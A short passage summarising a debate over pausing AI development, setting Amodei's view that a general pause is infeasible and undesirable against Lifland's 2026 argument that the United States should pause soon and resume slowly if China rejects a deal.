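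Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about an international slowdown. If China refused a deal, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.
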